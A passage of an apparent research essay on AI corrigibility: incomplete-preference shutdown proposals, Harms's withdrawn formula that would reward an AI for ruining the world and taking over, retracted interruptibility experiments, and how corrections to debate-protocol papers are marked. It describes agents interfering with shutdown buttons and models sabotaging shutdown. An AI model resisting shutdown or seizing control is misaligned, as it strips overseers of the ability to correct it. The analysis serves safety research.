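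Wentworth and Lorell take a missing preference to mean that the agent refuses to swap either way, while Petersen takes it to mean that either choice is acceptable. Wentworth was therefore right to withdraw his claim about the committee he described in 2019, which refuses swaps it would benefit from accepting. But his later claim that incomplete preferences in general make agents miss out on such swaps is too broad.

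Petersen also considers whether repeated choices could gradually fill the gaps in an agent's preferences, which he calls trammelling. An agent that has traded A for B may unexpectedly be offered A−, a worse version of A. Although it can't rank A− against B, it is no longer free to choose either, because accepting A− would leave it worse off than when it had A.

Petersen proves a limit to this if comparability is transitive. Options then fall into groups, and the agent can rank options within a group but not across groups. However many choices it faces, it can still choose freely between the best options of the different groups. For Thornley's agent, each shutdown time could be such a group, and the agent would still have no preference between the best short trajectory and the best long one. The proof doesn't cover agents that face both chance events and options they had never considered,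 as a real agent would. Petersen relies on a conceptual argument for choices that the agent can foresee.

### Would the agent leave the button alone?

Wentworth replied that Petersen had proved the wrong thing. An agent with a preferential gap between a plan in which somebody presses the button and a plan in which nobody does could pick either one, then stop people from changing the outcome. Wentworth wanted an agent that never spends resources to cause or prevent a button press, but still works for better results in both cases.

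Petersen agreed that free choice between plans isn't enough. He said Thornley's other requirements would stop the agent from interfering, but that he hadn't yet worked out exactly how an agent would behave if it combined them with his own rule.

Wentworth worried that the agent might trade across the gap, sometimes causing a press and sometimes preventing one. The pizza example can be adapted to show how. Suppose the fact-finder has to plan for two equally likely situations. In situation 1, it is heading for a late shutdown with four facts but can cause an early shutdown with three. In situation 2, it is heading for an early shutdown with three facts but can prevent this and shut down late with five. Interfering costs nothing. It has four possible plans:

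| Plan | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never interfere | Late, 4 facts | Early, 3 facts |
| Interfere in both | Early, 3 facts | Late, 5 facts |
| Only cause a press | Early, 3 facts | Early, 3 facts |
| Only prevent a press | Late, 4 facts | Late, 5 facts |

Interfering in both situations leaves the chance of an early shutdown at one half, and the agent discovers five facts instead of four when it shuts down late, so this plan is better than never interfering. The agent can't rank the other two plans against either of these or against each other. Petersen's rule allows every plan except the one people want, which is never interfering.

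The agent's preferences are still incomplete, since it can't rank the three remaining plans. So an agent can keep a gap in its preferences and still interfere with the button. Another commenter told Petersen that agents with such gaps face a general dilemma. An agent that refuses to trade across the gap passes up a gain, and one that accepts behaves like Wentworth and Lorell's negotiating committee. Petersen disagreed, because his rule always leaves the agent some options to choose freely between. But in this example, those options don't include never interfering.

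The objection therefore applies only to an agent that expects opportunities to move its shutdown both earlier and later, gains more from them than it loses by interfering, and can stick to a plan it made before knowing which opportunity would come. If the agent lost one fact each time it interfered, it would end up with two facts after an early shutdown or four after a late one, which is worse than never interfering. If it decided only after learning its situation, and compared only the outcomes still available, it would not prefer to interfere. Thornley's further requirements might also rule out the harmful plans, but in a case like this the agent would have to forgo a gain.

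Designers might accept such a loss, since an agent can miss some gains and still be useful. They would then need to make sure that neither the agent nor its training removes the restriction. Wentworth and Lorell note that a designer or training process could have the same effect as the agent's own commitment by optimising the agent's preferences beforehand.

### Training for a gap

Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues have worked on training such agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). *ShutdownMod* (2026), a paper on shutdown evaluations, cites this work. Random choice between short and long trajectories would be encouraging, but an indifferent agent could also choose at random. To rule out indifference, experimenters would have to add a few facts to one trajectory and check that the agent still doesn't consistently choose it. They would also have to offer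 the agent profitable ways to hasten and to delay its shutdown, since the example above shows that a gap alone may not stop it from taking them.

The experiments in which language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism don't test this proposal, because nobody had trained those models to have gaps in their preferences about when they shut down. Benavoli and colleagues' case for incomplete preferences doesn't directly support the proposal either, because it concerns gaps in people's preferences, and their shutdown game uses a single utility model.

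Another objection is that anyone who can build a capable agent with gaps in its preferences could build a similar one with complete preferences, which might well be simpler. This gives a reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce Thornley's design, though it doesn't show that the design fails. Developers would have to train for the gaps deliberately and keep checking for them as the agent became more capable.

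## What happens when an author withdraws a claim?

Wentworth withdrew his defence of incomplete preferences after Soares persuaded him that it was wrong. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, found a counterexample to his own formula for measuring corrigibility, which he had published in 2024. In November 2025 he reported that the formula would reward an AI for ruining the world. He discarded it but kept the strategy it was meant to support. Critics who have taken back a counterexample to somebody else's proposal are harder to find.

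### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms (2024) argued in *0. CAST* that developers should train an AI to care only about corrigibility, an approach called "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). An AI that also has other goals may resist correction when it interferes with those goals. An AI that cares only about corrigibility would still do useful work, because its human would ask for it. Harms did this research independently of MIRI, and he thought it most prudent to stop making AI more capable until safety research caught up.

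His measure of corrigibility multiplied how much the AI increases its human's power by how similar her values remain to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. The second factor was meant to stop the AI from brainwashing her.

Harms used "power" to mean how much a person's actions make the world better by her own values. In his example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite food 90 per cent of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of the other foods at random. Her average meal is worth 44.5 to her. It would be worth 13.3 if somebody with random tastes placed the order, and the difference, about 31, is her power. Her power rises to almost 57 if the servants always bring what she orders. But if they read her body language and bring her favourite food whatever she orders, it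 falls to zero, because her orders make no difference.

### The minus sign

To get this zero point, Harms subtracted one average from another. Suppose that people's actions reveal exactly what they value, and that the AI can bring about any world it likes. Let *f*(*r*, *s*) be the world it brings about when the human's real values are *r* and her action expresses the values *s*. Draw two sets of values, *v* and *v*′, independently from a fixed distribution that favours simple ones. Then:

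power = average of *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*)) − average of *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*′))

Both terms measure how good the world is according to *v*, and in both the human's real values are *v*′. Her action expresses *v* in the first term and *v*′ in the second, so the difference is how much better the world is, according to *v*, when her action expresses *v* instead of *v*′.

Harms thought an AI maximising this quantity would do whatever the human's action called for, because that makes the first term as large as possible. The AI would also gain by making the second term small, but in that term it sees only *v*′, so he thought it couldn't do much damage to *v* in particular.

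He overlooked that the AI doesn't need to know *v* if it can create a world that is terrible by almost anyone's values. It can compare the human's real values with the ones her action expresses, obey her if they differ, and ruin the world if they match, as they always do in the second term.

Suppose there are two equally likely value systems. Each gives 1 to its own best world and 0 to the other's, and both give −1 to a ruined world. The two AIs then score as follows:

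| | Obedient AI | AI that ruins the world on a match |
|---|---|---|
| *v* and *v*′ are the same | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| *v* and *v*′ differ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |

When *v* and *v*′ are the same, the two terms cancel, so the AI loses nothing by ruining the world. When they differ, the AI obeys in the first term and benefits from a ruined world in the second. In reality, people usually act on their own values, so *v* and *v*′ are almost always the same and the AI ruins the world.

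The incentive gets stronger as the ruined world gets worse. If both value systems gave that world −100, the destructive AI would score 50.5, while the obedient one would still score 0.5. Harms concluded that the AI would make itself incorrigible, take over, and seek out whatever would most horrify people with typical values, possibly including torture.

Carey's robot also went wrong because of a sign, but its programmers had mistyped a correct formula. Harms wrote the minus sign on purpose, and a programmer who copied his formula exactly would have built the destructive AI.

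### Seventeen months in public

Harms published the formula on 9 June 2024 and withdrew it on 19 November 2025. In the original post, he called the formalism "assuredly wrong", warned against using it to train a powerful AI, and listed several faults. For example, an agent that gave every moment equal weight might refuse to shut down, because its human might want its help later.

He had noticed a milder form of the problem. He wrote that the AI could score well by making each person's ideal world as bad as possible by everyone else's values, and that the second term probably needed more thought. But he still assumed the AI would obey.

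Readers examined the proposal but mostly asked about other parts of it. One pointed out that the similarity requirement would prevent the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others, and Harms agreed. Another asked whether the AI could force its human to order pizza because pizza was easy to provide. Harms showed that this would reduce the human's power to zero, since her order would no longer depend on her values.

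The author found the flaw while working through a toy problem at the request of a researcher who posts as Towards_Keeperhood. He wrote that no other reader seemed to have noticed it, but that few people had scrutinised the mathematics. As far as he knew, no other MIRI researcher had vetted it seriously. He thought the most important lesson was not to trust his mathematics.

### Repairs that Harms considered

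The obvious repair is to delete the second term, which would give the obedient AI in the example a score of 1 and the destructive one a score of 0. But Harms worried that when the human's action was ambiguous, the AI would have a reason to serve whatever most possible value systems have in common, and under most of them, it might be good for the AI to gather power. The AI would also have a reason to give the human a better way to communicate, but it might gather power until she expressed herself clearly.

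He also considered keeping the second term but drawing a third set of values, *v*\*, to represent the human's real values in that term. The term then becomes the average of *v*(*f*(*v*\*, *v*′)), so the real and expressed values no longer always match. In the example, the obedient AI still scores 0.5, but the destructive one falls to 0.25.

This removes the particular trick that Harms found, but the minus sign remains. Suppose the AI can also build a version of each best world that is worth 1 to its own value system and −1 to the other. An AI that obeys by building these versions scores 1, which is higher than the ordinary obedient AI's score. Harms objected that the repair made the formula more complicated, kept the minus sign and didn't seem to capture what power means. He decided to discard the formalism except as a cautionary tale.

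### What else he took back

Harms still thinks CAST is right, which is consistent with the withdrawal because the strategy never depended on the formula. He had recommended training an AI on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, since he trusted people to notice bad behaviour in a concrete case more than he trusted an equation. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), from five months before the withdrawal, also describes the aim in words, as an AI whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. A reader who reviewed *0. CAST* after the withdrawal hadn't paid much attention to the formalism and didn't see why it would matter for current ways of building AI.

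The other two retreats weaken the strategy more. Harms had argued that an almost-corrigible AI would help its developers correct its remaining faults, and so would tend to become more corrigible. He called this an attractor basin, like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside. Even in 2024 he wasn't sure this effect would dominate, because there was also reason to think such an AI would become less corrigible over time.

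Jeremy Gillen, another researcher, convinced him that the image hides the fact that two AIs can behave almost equally well and still be built very differently. Suppose neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. The AI's behaviour would put it near the bottom of the bowl. But to improve it further, the developers would have to switch to another architecture and build an almost entirely new mind, which might not be corrigible at all.

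A commenter replied that developers might not need such large changes, and that if they did, they would have to be careful to land in the basin again. Someone else asked how developers could tell whether they had landed in it. Gillen developed the criticism in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, published in December 2025.

Harms also became more pessimistic about testing. A mechanic can change parts until an engine stops making a grinding noise, then drive the car to find out whether the fault is still there. Developers can't safely do this with a very powerful AI, because a failure might be irreversible. They could remove every warning sign they know how to look for and be left with an AI that only looks safe. Harms now expects developers to run out of visible warning signs long before an AI is robustly corrigible, unless researchers have a much better theory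 of how minds work. The reviewer thought this was a problem with current training methods, not with CAST.

That is partly fair, since any other goal would face the same problem. But CAST was attractive largely because developers were supposed to be able to recover from a near miss. They would have to notice the miss and make a change that doesn't cause a worse one, and Harms is now less confident that they could do either. His remaining case is mostly that corrigibility is simpler to specify than human values, and that a near miss at human values would be a catastrophe.

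### Counterexamples that their authors took back

The clearest withdrawal of a counterexample concerns an experiment with two reinforcement learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. If people keep interrupting a learner when it is about to earn a reward, it may learn to avoid interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that Q-learning is already safe in this respect and that Sarsa can easily be made safe. Q-learning estimates how much reward an action would lead to if the best actions always followed, so forcing it to take a worse action afterwards needn't lower the estimate.

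In *Outdated*, Richard Möhn had learners balance a pole on a moving cart and interrupted them whenever the cart went more than 1 unit to the right of the centre. He reported that interrupted Sarsa learners spent four to six times as many time steps on the left as uninterrupted ones, and interrupted Q-learning learners two to three times as many. Both seemed to be learning to avoid the place where they were interrupted.

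Even if these figures had been right, they wouldn't have refuted the theorem. As Möhn noted, the proof for Q-learning assumes that the learner visits every state infinitely often and that people interrupt it according to a particular scheme. The proof also allows interruptions to influence the learner while it learns. His experiment challenged the expectation that ordinary learners would behave as the theorem describes.

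Armstrong, whose theorem was in question, pointed out an error in the counting. Möhn counted time steps only while the cart was within 1 unit of the centre. Suppose a cart spends 100 steps on the left and 50 on the right, then crosses that boundary. If Möhn interrupts it there, the count stays at 100 to 50. An uninterrupted cart can go past the boundary, come back and spend another 50 steps on the right, which makes the count 100 to 100. The interrupted learner then appears to avoid the right, although both behaved identically until the crossing.

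Möhn, posting as rmoehn, explained the error and adopted another researcher's suggestion to stop counting in both conditions once the cart crosses the line. After that change, it was no longer obvious that interruptions pushed the cart to the left. In one set of results, Sarsa spent 6.7 steps on the left for each step on the right without interruptions and barely more, 7.2, with them. Q-learning's ratio still rose from 0.9 to 3.0. But results varied a lot between runs, and in some the interrupted learner spent more of its time on the right.

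Möhn added a note at the top of the old notebook saying that its conclusions "appear not to hold up". He also published a revised edition, *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, whose abstract describes the conclusion as one he previously thought he could draw. The old notebook doesn't include dates for the claim's first publication or the note, so it's unclear how long the claim stood, but its last recorded runs are from 1 March 2017. The withdrawal doesn't settle whether interruptions have an effect in practice, because noisy data don't rule one out.

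A second case fits less well, because its author was describing strange behaviour, not trying to refute a proposal. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave oddly narrow and confident answers. In the original title, janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard alignment method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model. OpenAI later explained that it had trained the model to imitate human-written answers and top-rated answers from models.

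In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus announced the correction separately so that more people would see it. Janus was surprised by the mistake and couldn't remember exactly how the assumption went unquestioned. The observations still stood, but they were no longer evidence against RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* later reported, from early experiments, that the narrowing was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in a model trained with RLHF.

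Some smaller withdrawals appear in the same document as the original claim. Christiano replaced his story about an AI that simulates every atom this way, and Yudkowsky partly took back his objection about a million predictors. Other withdrawals are probably in comment threads where few people would find them. Still, public withdrawals of counterexamples seem to be rare.

### Why are there so few?

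One possible reason so few claims are withdrawn is that most counterexamples are correct. Some are short proofs that anyone can check, such as Turner's argument about an agent with ten possible outcomes. Under the worst-case standard, a critic needs only a plausible story, which is hard to get wrong. The small number of withdrawals therefore doesn't show that many bad objections are still in circulation.

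An objection that hasn't been withdrawn may still be unsound, because people seldom check objections as carefully as they would check a proof. Readers had more reason to look for faults in Harms's formula, since it was a proposal, yet nobody else noticed its flaw for 17 months. There are also few people to check. In an interview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Harms said that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility. Mistaken objections probably attract even less attention than flawed proposals. A proposal that fails in use can cause visible harm, but when a mistaken objection discourages people from using a good method, nobody sees what the method would have achieved.

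Many objections are also too informal to refute outright. Möhn had to retreat because his objection relied on a way of counting that could be wrong, and janus because the post depended on a fact about how OpenAI had trained a model. Yudkowsky's example of workers who can't invent Hessian-free optimization contains no such number or fact. If one way of dividing up the work succeeded, he could still say that the workers no longer understood what the whole team was doing. Informality probably explains more of the shortage of withdrawals than a lack of checking does, since even a careful reader may find nothing in an informal objection that would force its author to withdraw it.

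Authors may also change their minds but lose interest in the subject and never write about it. How often this happens is hard to measure, but Wentworth might never have written up his reversal if Thornley's contest entry hadn't made the subject relevant again.

More people would look for errors if they had a reason to. A commenter on Harms's withdrawal suggested turning his formula into an exercise. Readers would see the formalism, the case for it, and a warning that it is dangerously broken, with the answer hidden. Critics could do the same with objections they no longer believe.

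## How do papers and forum posts mark a claim that has been disputed or overturned?

Harms left his withdrawn formula online and put a warning above it, so anyone who finds the original post sees immediately that the formula is broken. The warning is a correction notice, a note on the original page or paper about a later correction, objection or withdrawal. Many of the other documents in these disputes have no notice, or have one that is easy to miss. The table gives dates where they matter, because a page can only include what had happened by its date.

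| Document | Notice | Who wrote it | Does it lead to the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2018 critique of iterated amplification | Replies between the paragraphs | Christiano | Yes, but nothing after 2018 |
| Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post, as of August 2026 | None | – | Only through an automatic list of links |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate paper, July 2026 | Footnote about an error in an earlier preprint | The paper's authors | It describes the fix but doesn't identify the faulty version |
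| The June 2025 post announcing their protocol | None in the text | – | Barnes's objection is in the comments |
| UK AI Security Institute's page for the paper, December 2025 | None | – | No |
| Holtman's corrigibility paper, April 2020 | List of changes since version 1 | Holtman | No, the main objections came later |
| *0. CAST*, as of May 2026 | Two edits | Harms | Yes |
| Harms's 2024 post containing the formula | Warning at the top | Harms | Yes |
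| Potham and Harms' paper, June 2025 | None | – | No, the withdrawal came later |

### Replies beside the objection, or far below it

Yudkowsky's critique is the easiest of these to read fairly. Christiano's replies appear directly after the paragraphs they answer. When Yudkowsky saw a possible way around his objection about a million predictors, he added an edit and kept the original passage.

The text of the exchange accurately records what the two men thought in 2018, but it has no note about the relay experiment, the later clarifications of the proposal or Christiano's argument from GPT-3. A newcomer could easily take it for the current state of the argument.

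The 2020 debate post has the opposite problem, because its text mentions none of the three replies that theorists have published. Two of them appear below the post in an automatic list of about 60 posts and comments that link to it. The software sorts the list by readers' votes, which puts an essay about AI takeover first, the 2025 announcement of prover-estimator debate 13th, and the 2024 post on doubly-efficient debate 26th. The list doesn't distinguish replies from posts that only cite the original. It also omits the third reply, the 2026 paper that did most to narrow the objection, because it covers only forum posts and comments.

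Parts of the record under that post are also missing or inaccessible. One reader reported that a document linked as an earlier statement of the problem was private, and another got a "permission denied" message from a different link. In the comments, someone promised a post about what obfuscated arguments mean for iterated amplification, but a later reader couldn't find it. One commenter deleted part of a criticism and left a note saying that the deleted point was invalid, so readers of the thread can no longer see what the point was.

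### A correction in a footnote

Brown-Cohen and colleagues report their error in a footnote to a sentence about stability in the debate paper's introduction. They explain what was wrong with the definition and who fixed it, but they give no version number or date for the faulty preprint, so somebody who cited the paper in 2025 can't tell from the footnote which version they relied on. The author list is a better clue, since the original paper had three authors and the new version has six.

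A person who reads only the abstract of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whether in the paper or on the UK AI Security Institute's page for it, can't learn that the main theorem ever had an error. The Institute's page reproduces the abstract as it stood in December 2025, which matches the July 2026 abstract word for word. It claims a guarantee "under certain stability assumptions", which is vague enough to fit both the old definition of stability and the new one. The Institute's page doesn't define stability, so the correction doesn't make anything on it false.

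The announcement's example makes it more misleading. It says that in a stable argument, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90 per cent probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95 per cent. Some arguments meet this condition under the old definition, but no argument whose subclaims matter can meet it under the corrected one, because Bob can make his errors coincide.

A commenter on the announcement noticed that the definition was very strict, because it required the error in the main claim to be smaller than the largest error in any subclaim. The commenter reasonably took this to mean that the protocol would reject many arguments. Nobody in the thread suggested that the definition might be wrong, and the post has no note about the later correction.

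Barnes complained about the paper's title in the same thread, but the title hasn't changed. A title matters more than most sentences in a paper because every citation repeats it to people who will never open the paper. Authors can reach those people by changing the title. Möhn's old notebook on interruptions is now called *Outdated*, and janus removed the mistaken claim about RLHF from the title of the post on mode collapse.

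### Warnings that cover part of a proposal

Harms did more than most authors to mark his withdrawal. In *0. CAST*, the opening post of his series, one of the key ideas he listed was that his formal measure solved a toy shutdown problem better than anything else he had seen. He kept that sentence and added an edit just below it, saying that the attempted formalism "failed catastrophically".

Because the edit was next to the claim, a reader who later reviewed the post and pasted in Harms's summary copied the edit too. The reader would probably not have copied a warning at the top of the page.

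Harms's other two retreats are harder to find. The summary still presents the attractor basin as a possible path to safe superintelligence. He mentions his change of mind only in a section he added near the end of the post, where he points to his list of flaws. The edits in the opening post are also undated, so readers have to get the date of the withdrawal from the automatic list of links.

Harms had also warned readers from the beginning by titling the mathematical post "Formal (Faux) Corrigibility" and describing its framework as fake. A general warning is honest, but readers can't learn from it which line is wrong. Those who expect a formula to be imperfect may still use it as a starting point, which is reasonable if the faults are small but very dangerous if the formula rewards an AI for ruining the world.

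A notice would therefore matter most on the 2025 paper by Potham and Harms, which proposes several ways to train a corrigible model. One is to reward the model according to a formal measure of corrigibility, for which the paper cites Harms's 2024 post, and then reuse what the model learns as a reward signal for language models. A team that followed this plan with the 2024 formula would train a model on the quantity that Harms later found to be catastrophic. The paper also presents the attractor basin as a key insight.

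The paper's June 2025 version predates the withdrawal and so couldn't have mentioned it. But a reader's comment under the corrected opening post recommends the paper, without any warning, as another version of the proposal. Anyone who follows that recommendation will find none of the post's notices in the paper.

### Holtman's list of changes

Holtman's paper has the clearest record of revisions in the table. The second version includes a section on what changed since the first. Holtman rewrote the notation to reach more readers, but said the proofs were the same at a deeper level. He corrected typographical errors in the text and proofs, and fixed rounding errors in his simulator that had made people press the button one time step late in a few printed runs. He also labelled a new passage on related work as an addition.

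Readers of the first version can tell from this whether they need to read the second. Holtman did it in a few paragraphs, and a similar section in the debate paper would have made clear which preprint had the faulty theorem.

But a list of changes covers only what the author decided to change. Yudkowsky and Turner criticised Holtman's abstract in 2021, in comments on a different piece he wrote. Nothing in the April 2020 paper directs readers to that discussion.

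### What the existing tools can and can't do

On arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, authors can replace or withdraw a paper, and earlier versions remain available. This works well when the authors accept the criticism, but a critic can't attach an objection to somebody else's paper and has to publish it elsewhere. Some conferences put their referees' reports online, but referees write these before the conference accepts the paper, so the reports can't record mistakes found later.

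Forums keep objections closer to the disputed claim than papers do, because anyone can comment on the same page. An author can also add a warning at any time without asking an editor. LessWrong lets people retract a comment, which strikes through the text but leaves it readable. The commenter on the 2020 post deleted their argument instead, but retracting it would have been better because readers could still learn from the mistake.

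All of this depends on the author's willingness to act. Wentworth retracted his 2019 claim about incomplete preferences in a new post, but copies of the old post made up to two years later have no notice in the text. Embarrassment is an unlikely explanation, since he had already admitted the error in public. Adding a notice would have taken him a minute, so he probably didn't think of it.

LessWrong's yearly review, which invites readers to look back at posts from an earlier year, doesn't depend on the author. Readers reviewed Harms's opening post this way. One person asked for a review of the list of flaws as well, but another doubted that anybody should review a post only about two months old. The review therefore covered the original proposal formally and its correction only informally.

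Reviewers can also introduce new mistakes. The reader who pasted in Harms's summary expected the formula to have a plausible fix. One suggestion was to halve the subtracted term, which the reader thought would stop the AI from ruining the universe, though not from gathering resources for its user. The change does prevent the ruin in the example with two value systems, because the obedient AI scores 0.75 and the destructive one 0.5.

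With ten equally likely value systems, though, the obedient AI scores 0.95 and the destructive one 1.3. The destructive AI loses points for ruining the world only when two randomly drawn value systems match, which happens less often when there are more systems. The reader called for testing and put "fix" in quotation marks, so this was a suggestion, not a claim to have solved the problem. But anyone who marked the formula "repaired" because of that suggestion would have been wrong.

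### What a useful record would contain

A separate record of disputed claims would not rely on authors to update their own pages. The debate paper's footnote shows why each entry should identify the version that contains an error. Each entry should also give a status to each claim rather than to the whole document, because in the CAST posts Harms withdrew a formula but kept the strategy. Entries need dates because a missing notice means little on a page that is older than the objection.

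An entry should also record who judged the claim and what they had read. Yudkowsky and Turner said they had read little or none of Holtman's paper. If an entry listed the paper only as "disputed by Yudkowsky and Turner", readers would assume that the two had found a fault in the proofs.

The most important part of marking a disputed claim is stating it exactly, because claims change as people cite them. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano wrote that obfuscated arguments "might be an important quantitative limitation". Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in experiments and is a likely outcome in some settings. That fairly summarizes what Barnes and Christiano believed, but omits how informal the evidence was.

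The 2020 post also makes a theoretical claim that is easy to confuse with the practical one. Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof of manageable length that a fast checker can confirm, where the checker is allowed to make random choices. They had originally hoped for much more. With debaters of unlimited computing power, the 2018 protocol reached PSPACE, and cross-examination extended this to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

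The 2025 protocol doesn't overturn this claim. Its main results cover problems for which a correct "yes" and a correct "no" both have proofs that a machine can check within some time limit, with the help of human judgement. If the debaters can run a check that long, these problems lie inside the 2020 boundary. The protocol reduces how much of the proof a human has to look at. Barnes and Christiano already thought debate might verify arguments too large for an unaided person, as long as the arguments were small compared with the computation used in training. A reader who sees that the obfuscated-arguments problem has been "mitigated" could easily think that debate had regained its original scope.

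An entry for the practical claim might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In debates between people, a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a few flaws that neither side can locate. A judge can't tell it apart from some honest arguments. |
| Made by | Barnes and Christiano, 2020 |
| Conditions | A few mistakes would also ruin the honest argument. Random checks are unlikely to find a mistake. The honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. |
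| Evidence | Example arguments on physics questions, with no success rates |
| Replies | Write out the whole argument (2024); prover-estimator debate (2025); random checks of arguments that tolerate mistakes (2026) |
| Errors in the replies | The main theorem of the 2025 reply was wrong in an earlier preprint. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report a fix, but their formal definition in July 2026 still has the old wording. |
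| Status | Narrowed, as of August 2026. It still applies to long arguments in which any mistake is fatal. |
| Basis for the status | A 2026 proof by Li and colleagues, which treats human judgement as a black box. Its authors include people who worked on the corrected 2025 paper. |
| Dissent | Barnes said in 2025 that the prover-estimator protocol doesn't solve her original examples. |
| Unknown | How many important arguments can tolerate mistakes, and whether trained AI systems would argue honestly under the new protocols |

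### Is it worth the effort?

An entry like this takes a lot of work. Sorting the roughly 60 items that link to the 2020 post would take ten hours at ten minutes each, and would still miss the most important reply, which doesn't link to it. The writer also has to understand the proofs well enough to notice that a corrected paper still contains the old definition. Someone then has to keep the entry up to date, because having no record is better than having one that still lists a claim as "unanswered" two years after the answer appeared.

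It would therefore make sense to start by marking the claims that people might build on. A broken formula that a later paper recommends as a training reward is more urgent than an old argument about a method nobody uses. For most other claims, the author could add a dated note next to the original sentence with a link to the reply. This would provide much of the benefit with very little effort.

A status label can also make a dispute look more settled than it is. "Narrowed" is accurate for the obfuscated arguments objection, but the objection could still be almost as serious as it was in 2020 if a mistake would invalidate most important arguments. A developer who sees only the label might assume that most would still hold.

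I would call a claim "contested" only if a critic names the step or assumption they reject. Applying the label to everything would be safer, but one persistent critic could then keep any claim contested forever. Barnes meets this standard because she says which examples the new protocol fails to handle. On Holtman's paper, Turner's question about how an agent could tell a person from a falling rock also meets it, but Yudkowsky's first comment, which expresses general disbelief, does not. A record could then list Turner's objection with Holtman's answer and leave out Yudkowsky's comment.
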